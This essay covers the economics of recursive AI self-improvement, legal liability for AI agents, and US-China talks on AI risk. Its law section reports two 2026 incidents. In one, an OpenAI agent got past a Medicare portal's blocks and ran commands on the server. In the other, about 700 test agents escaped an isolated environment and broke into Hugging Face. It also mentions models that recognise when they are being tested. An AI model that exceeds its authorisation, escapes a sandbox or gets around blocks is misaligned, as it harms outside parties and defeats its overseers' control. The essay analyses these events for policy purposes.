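The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated the gain in American productivity over ten years as

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

He took one estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and another that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. Together, these imply that using AI would be profitable for 4.6% of the work in the economy. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Since labour makes up only a little over half of total costs, this amounted to 14.4% of total costs.

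The formula limits the gain by the share of tasks AI affects, so even if AI did all of that work for free, the gain would be only 4.6%. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. His low estimate therefore comes more from the numbers he chose than from the formula.

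Acemoglu treated AI as a way of doing existing tasks more cheaply, and left out its effect on scientific discovery because he doubted that this would matter much within ten years. In models of explosive growth, machines also do research, including research that produces better machines. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outpaces diminishing returns. In industries from farming to semiconductors, diminishing returns have outweighed self-improvement so far, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

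Acemoglu assumed that rapid self-improvement would not matter in the period he studied, so his estimate is not evidence against it. Rapid progress inside AI companies would prove him wrong about the wider economy only if the better models also changed how other businesses work.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could instead slow down, even if AI did all the research, because each discovery could make the next one harder to find.

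Their model has three main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers need only a third as much computing power to train an equally good model. Research effort combines human researchers, the chips they use for experiments, and the chips that run AI assistants. Capability is a model's score on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). More effort raises efficiency, higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of this loop is

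return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. To apply this to an index, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. If the product of the factors is greater than 1, progress speeds up without new staff or chips. If it is less than 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding them.

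For the return to research, they use 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. Developers had to triple their effort each time efficiency tripled to maintain the same pace. For the response of capability to efficiency, they use 6.5, taken from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI score.

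They had almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they worked out what it would have to add:

1 × response of effort to capability × 6.5 > 1, so the response must exceed about 0.15

Each ECI point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

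To estimate the figure, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Tripling efficiency adds seven points, which would increase research effort by about 86%, but research effort needs to triple. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

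### How firm is the 9%?

Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It combines staff estimates for one model with the score of another, and the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in total research effort, although much of that effort is running experiments on expensive chips. An older estimate in the paper is that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive increases the total by only about 59%, or 3% a point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used his own model to estimate that it would have to be five to ten times stronger.

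Other estimates of the inputs can reverse the answer. The paper cites research suggesting that algorithmic efficiency, counting improvements at every stage of development, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point. A return of 9% would then be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return to research again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

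A regulator could not safely rely on the comparison between 15% and 9%, because a reasonable change in assumptions could reverse which number is larger. The calculation still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who expects an explosion must believe that better models add much more to research than past ones did, or that new ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as history suggests.

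### Where the loop could stall

Even a loop that passes the test may later fail it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they reduce the computing power it uses to almost nothing, training becomes about twice as efficient and the gains stop, because the other process still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

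Shortages of computing power could have the same effect. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a thousand AI researchers have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas, adding another thousand won't help much. Some algorithms also improve results only at very large scale, so developers would have to wait for bigger data centres to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

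The loop may also improve only some abilities. An AI system can quickly learn tasks where a program checks the answer, such as making code run faster, and these tasks are also useful for developing AI. It may be much slower to learn how to manage a hospital or judge which scientific questions are worth asking. Developers could then see rapid progress on benchmarks with little effect on national income.

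However, the calibration leaves out a financial feedback loop. Better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data, leading to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues set this loop aside because it works more slowly, but it could make up some of the shortfall over several years. It would also relieve some of the shortages if chip factories and power stations could expand fast enough.

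### A doubling at Anthropic

In November METR published new evidence from the 11 weeks its researchers had spent at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and thought progress might actually be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast as before.

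METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that any of these might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. The choice of starting point also matters, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Much of the case rests on three unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then carried on at the old pace.

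A doubling does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. In the model, a loop of strength below 1 still multiplies the effect of new staff and chips. If those keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of strength 0.5 eventually makes algorithmic progress twice as fast as it would be with no loop (1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2). If Anthropic then stopped expanding, progress would slow. But a loop of strength above 1 would also double the speed of progress before increasing it further, so METR's result fits both cases.

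The trend after the doubling matters more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

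The answer depends heavily on weak data such as the staff polls. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham's method, a doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about four and a half points above Mythos 5. Taken literally, the answers could mean that the loop was already self-sustaining. METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and because speeding up an engineer does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

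That caution is warranted because even skilled people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about whether AI slows programmers down today.

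### What has reached the wider economy

Outside the AI companies, researchers already see AI changing how people work much more than what they produce. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. AI researchers face similar limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, as a sign of progress, that each Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as before, but this need not mean eight times as much research.

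Surveys of companies find even less effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, more than twice Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. Their forecasts may be no more reliable than programmers' estimates of how long their own work takes.

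The clearest signs of AI's effect on the labour market concern young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming, with jobs that it can't. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Their method can separate the effect of AI from a bad year at a particular firm, but it can less easily rule out other causes that affect the same occupations, such as the slump in technology hiring that began in 2022.

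These studies can guide policy on training and unemployment. They are less useful for predicting whether AI will speed up its own development, because a company can accelerate its own research long before the results show up in national statistics. An official who waited for productivity growth to rise before acting would probably act too late.

### Growth against catastrophe

Economics can also help officials decide how much risk to accept. Charles Jones of Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), imagines a society that can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop. Each year of use increases consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

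growth rate > annual risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with a value of 6, in line with what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. At first the right-hand side is 1% × 6 = 6%, less than the 10% gain, so the society goes ahead. As people get richer they have more to lose, and once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption they should stop.

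How soon they reach that point depends on how much they value extra wealth. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her well-being, the society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about a third. Under another standard assumption, in which each doubling adds less than the last, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the cost at the start would be 12%, and the society should never begin.

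Nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of ten, so these numbers are too uncertain to base a policy on. Jones's model does show that faster growth alone can't justify every risk. It also shows that safety research may be very valuable, since halving the risk changes the answer as much as doubling growth. If AI also cured diseases, people could reasonably accept more danger, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

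A company deciding how fast to develop AI receives much of the revenue from moving quickly, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and the usual remedies are a tax, a rule, or liability for damage. Liability is useless after extinction, and a company that causes a smaller disaster may not have enough money to pay for it. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that society should adopt a technology gradually if it learns about the dangers over time and some of the damage is irreversible. Businesses that ignore part of the damage will adopt it too fast. When the potential damage grows with the technology's power, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. The argument is harder to apply when a competitor abroad will not slow down.

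### Who measures the loop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy turns one of these economic quantities into a safety rule. The company crosses a threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to be monitoring its own AI development by then and to have made its models harder to steal. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

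The company that must take the precautions also decides when they are required, mostly from data that only it can see. That gives it a reason to report slow progress. But it is also preparing to sell shares, which gives it a reason to report fast progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of a dramatic report that appeared so close to the sale without its best evidence. He describes METR's assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, although METR takes no money from the companies it assesses.

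Anthropic's own index of automation has the same weakness. The company said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings. The number may be roughly right, but Claude could lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the progress, and outsiders can't tell whether it took over the difficult parts or the routine ones. METR (2026) had earlier found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed.

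Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions in the November report make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. The argument is serious, but also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. It applies less to some figures than to others, since the growth of total research spending reveals much less than a description of a new training method.

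To get better data, Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could safely release, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They know of no public data on spending on running AI, and Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, confirm that frontier companies do not report systematically on how much of their research AI does. Spending data would help check opinions about AI's contribution, because a company that wants to keep costs down will spend more on running AI only if it expects the AI to contribute more. On one method in the paper, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half. The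 multiplier comes from old estimates, so it is too early to write the 50% into law, but an auditor could verify a spending share much more easily than an engineer's impression of her own productivity.

Companies could also run experiments, giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, then comparing their progress. The results would show how easily one substitutes for the other, which existing studies have not settled. But the experiments would be expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for a result that might bring it more regulation.

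Economists more widely have begun to study these questions. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, lists nine challenges, including growth, innovation, income distribution and safety risks. Better data would narrow the range of plausible answers, but economists would still have to estimate the behavior of future systems from the performance of weaker ones. The elasticity of 9%, for example, describes the models of the past two years, and the people most worried about self-improvement expect the next models to be different.

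## Law: who answers for an agent that breaks in

Lawyers already have real events to work with, while economists have to estimate what future systems will do. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser) broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in those tasks. OpenAI, which ran the agents in the two cases below, says it never intended the break-ins. Criminal law punishes a person who breaks in, and civil law makes a careless person pay for the damage, but both are hard to apply when the intruder is an AI agent.

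### Two break-ins

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent got the server to run instructions sent through the public page without needing a password. It then read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

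OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email of 10 September went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

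Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

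The other break-in happened in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark in an environment meant to be isolated. According to Sibenco, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then got into Hugging Face's systems. METR reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Because of the attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found the Medicare breach.

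### Who intended it?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking" (TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). The most relevant Australian federal offence carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a person caused unauthorised access to restricted data, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised.

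They could probably prove the access. Data counts as restricted only if an access control system protects it, and OpenAI's lawyers would point out that the agent never needed a password. But Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). A person causes access if her conduct substantially contributes to it, so the employee who started the test may have caused the access.

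Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explains that an agent has no legal personality and so can't intend or know anything in law. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intent and knowledge, which he expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

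Australian law offers one way around this, because a court can hold a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI gave agents internet access even though it knew they might force their way past obstacles. But carelessness about a risk falls short of permitting a crime, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew in June what the agent was doing.

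The Hugging Face attack is a somewhat stronger case, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended its agents to attack the machines in the test, not an outside company's, so prosecutors would still have to connect that intention to the break-in at Hugging Face. They would have a much better case if staff had noticed the agents outside the test and let them continue.

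Reports differ on whether the Medicare breach was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, while Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The second account is safer because no court has considered the question. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so it is too early to say that the criminal law failed.

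### Negligence

A victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended harm. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

A court could reasonably find that a company sending a powerful agent onto the internet owes some duty of care to the owners of the websites the agent visits. That duty is less certain when the only loss is financial. Courts are much more willing to protect people from injury and property damage, and neither break-in physically hurt anyone.

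Whether OpenAI breached the duty depends on what it should have expected. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, recommends human approval for higher-risk actions, monitoring during a task, and a way to halt the agent. If OpenAI had none of these, a court might well find it careless. But the agency published the guidance on 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare breach, so it is better evidence for future cases. An expert witness would have to show that these precautions were already standard in June.

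Walsh thought OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. This would have worked, but the agent's task required looking things up online. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, and they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Reasonable precautions therefore have to include noticing when an agent goes wrong. In the Medicare case, that took OpenAI 54 days. After July, OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another break-in.

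Causation is easier to prove. A criminal's free choice can break the chain between a careless act and the damage, but an agent isn't a person, so a court would probably not treat its decision the same way. OpenAI could still argue that Services Australia was partly at fault for running an old portal with a serious flaw. In practice, the harder problem was finding out whom to sue. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI held the evidence.

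The Medicare claim is weakest on loss. Staff worked overnight to investigate, but Services Australia would have had to repair the flaw anyway, and the information the agent took later became public. Hugging Face probably has a better claim, since it had to respond to an attack on its working systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue for losses of at least $5,000, including the cost of responding to an intrusion. But they have to prove a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent, and Congress excluded claims for negligently designed software.

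### Servant or product?

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the Medicare agent had been a human researcher, this rule might well have covered the break-in, because the agent was looking for the statistics it had been sent to find. But the rule requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and software can't be one.

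Judges can reach a similar result without calling software an employee. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software, but the case offers less help to a stranger whose server an agent has attacked, because it concerned information given to the airline's own customer.

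Product liability would treat the agent as a manufactured item. A manufacturer can be liable for damage from a defective product even if it took care, so the victim doesn't have to prove what its engineers knew. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot to go ahead. The European Union's new product liability directive includes software and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies or government agencies.

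Product liability doesn't fit either break-in well, because OpenAI was testing its agents internally and had not sold them. It would be more useful if a hospital bought an agent that then broke into a supplier's network. Even then, the developer could blame the hospital's instructions and the hospital could blame the model, and a court would need the agent's logs to decide between them.

### Australia's answer

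The Australian review recommended considering a new offence that does not depend on intent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024, under which a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures.

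This offence would make both break-ins easier to prosecute, but courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable. OpenAI could point to the isolated environment in July, while prosecutors could point to the lack of effective monitoring. The offence would also be hard to apply to open-weight models. The developer of a model such as GLM-5.2 could be responsible for creating it but have no way to stop someone who removed its safeguards and set it to work.

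The government also plans a regulator with the power to fine companies, and six duties for AI developers. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent assessments, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 but has not announced the size of the fines or when they will start. Albanese said the law would require companies to report incidents, though the recommendation was only that the government "consider" this.

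Companies can currently choose whether to tell anyone about an AI breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. TimesLIVE suggests the new rule may follow an existing Australian requirement to disclose intrusions within 72 hours. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did.

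The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. It could also give a company a reason not to look, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company finds something. HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible, but a company that never checks its logs would have nothing to report, so the law also needs a duty to monitor.

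### Rules already written for AI

The European Union and some American states have already passed laws on frontier AI. These are the main reporting duties in three of them:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
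| California's SB 53 | All developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The European fine is the only one likely to worry a large developer. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The European duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both break-ins. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

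These laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach even if all of them had been in force. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But an agent's copying of some aggregate statistics in Australia would be hard to call a serious incident, and most of the European duties apply to models on the EU market, while this model was internal.

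California's definition is narrower still. It covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack is closest to the last category because the agents escaped from their test environment, but a lawyer could still argue that they exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. Legislators wanted to spare companies from reporting every minor fault, but they also left out some near misses that could warn of more serious incidents.

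Another approach relies on private auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have encouraged developers to volunteer for certification, but made it harder for victims to win compensation if the certifier was wrong. AB 1405, another Californian proposal, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct. It would not by itself have required frontier developers to be audited.

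The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the work. The agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding. It may still have some legal effect, because American consumer-protection officials can act against companies that mislead the public and have often done so over broken privacy promises. They might treat a false claim about an AI audit the same way, but this would not compensate Hugging Face or Services Australia.

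### Can existing law act in time?

Before the breach, the Australian government mostly expected to adapt its existing laws. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (April 2026) listed ongoing review and adaptation of laws among the ways it was keeping people safe. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) concluded that the health legislation it reviewed, including the law on Medicare benefits, would probably need only minor changes. The review may be right about AI that doctors use, but it was not about an agent attacking a health portal from abroad.

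Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, have looked more broadly at which existing American statutes officials could use to oversee frontier models, including the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Officials can use existing powers at once, as they did in the June directive to Anthropic. Common law can also adapt, and judges can learn from real cases before they settle on a rule. A legislature that had written a detailed AI law in 2022 would probably have concentrated on chatbots and missed agents.

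The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* argues against relying on existing bodies. It accepts that Australia's medical and aviation regulators are best placed to deal with AI in their own fields, but argues that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. The Medicare breach supports this to some extent. It hit a health portal, but it raised questions about how an American company tests its models, which no health regulator was supervising.

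A more serious objection is that negligence law compensates people after a loss, and a case can take years. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. The threat of a lawsuit can still make companies careful in advance, but only if they expect to pay roughly what their mistakes cost, and a large disaster could bankrupt them before they paid in full.

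The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for near misses. When an AI system causes a small loss in a way that might easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that danger. For example, if one breach in 100,000 led to a disaster costing $50 billion, each breach would carry an expected cost of $500,000:

1 / 100,000 × $50 billion = $500,000

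This would make the Medicare breach expensive even though it did little damage. But nobody could defend the one-in-100,000 figure in court, and a tenfold error in it would change the award tenfold. Australian courts also generally reserve punitive damages for conscious wrongdoing, so the claim would raise the problem of intent again.

Compulsory insurance would take effect earlier. Cristian Trout, another researcher, has proposed a scheme modelled on the insurance rules for nuclear power. American reactor operators must carry about $500 million of insurance for each site, and the industry shares the cost of a larger accident up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Under Trout's proposal, AI developers would be liable, up to a limit, for certain catastrophes even if they had taken care, and would have to insure against them. An insurer could then refuse to cover agents with internet access unless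 the developer monitored them, or charge less to developers that did.

An insurer could probably have improved OpenAI's record-keeping, because a 54-day delay in noticing a break-in is easy to understand and price. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would be much harder. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents, but these two break-ins are little evidence of how often an agent might disable a hospital. In 2026 some insurers began excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they don't think they can price it yet. Governments would also have to cover losses above the limit, as they do for nuclear accidents, so the public would still bear part of the risk.

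The damage in both break-ins was limited enough for slow legal remedies to help somewhat. Services Australia could repair the flaw, and Hugging Face can still seek compensation. If an agent had wiped a hospital's records during an emergency, neither remedy would have helped the patients. Only precautions during the test, such as an alarm when the agent tried to get past a block and a person with the authority to stop the agent, could have prevented that harm. A regulator can require such precautions before a test, while a court can penalise a company for lacking them.

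Researchers including Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed that developers also design agents to obey the law, and that the law give agents duties but not rights. An agent trained this way would have treated the Medicare portal's refusal as final, whatever its operator wanted. Courts could also judge the agent's conduct against its legal duties without having to find a human intention behind it. But a regulator would need evidence that the agent obeys the law when unsupervised, which is hard to get from a model that recognises when it is being tested.

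## Security studies: could rival states agree to slow down?

American law can require precautions of a developer in San Francisco but not of a laboratory in Beijing. A government that slows its own companies may therefore worry that a rival will use the time to catch up. Researchers in security studies, the field that examines how states threaten, deter and bargain with each other, have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons.

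### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower frontier development in an open letter. Anthropic's chief executive also argued for a slowdown that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

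Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the second step needs an antitrust waiver, since competitors can't normally agree to hold back their products, and that the third has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

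The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump did not, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agreed that competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

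Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also pushes everyone else to go faster.

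### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts. The main difference is that only the American text calls AI "super intelligence". The United States promised the next exchange by November, and China promised it in November.

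The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave leaders a quick way to explain an accident, though it didn't remove any weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission would trigger a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a call only for something more serious, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would therefore trigger a call by Triolo's standard but not by Chan's.

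Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Even that may not be enough, because a government can't warn the other about an incident that the company itself hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

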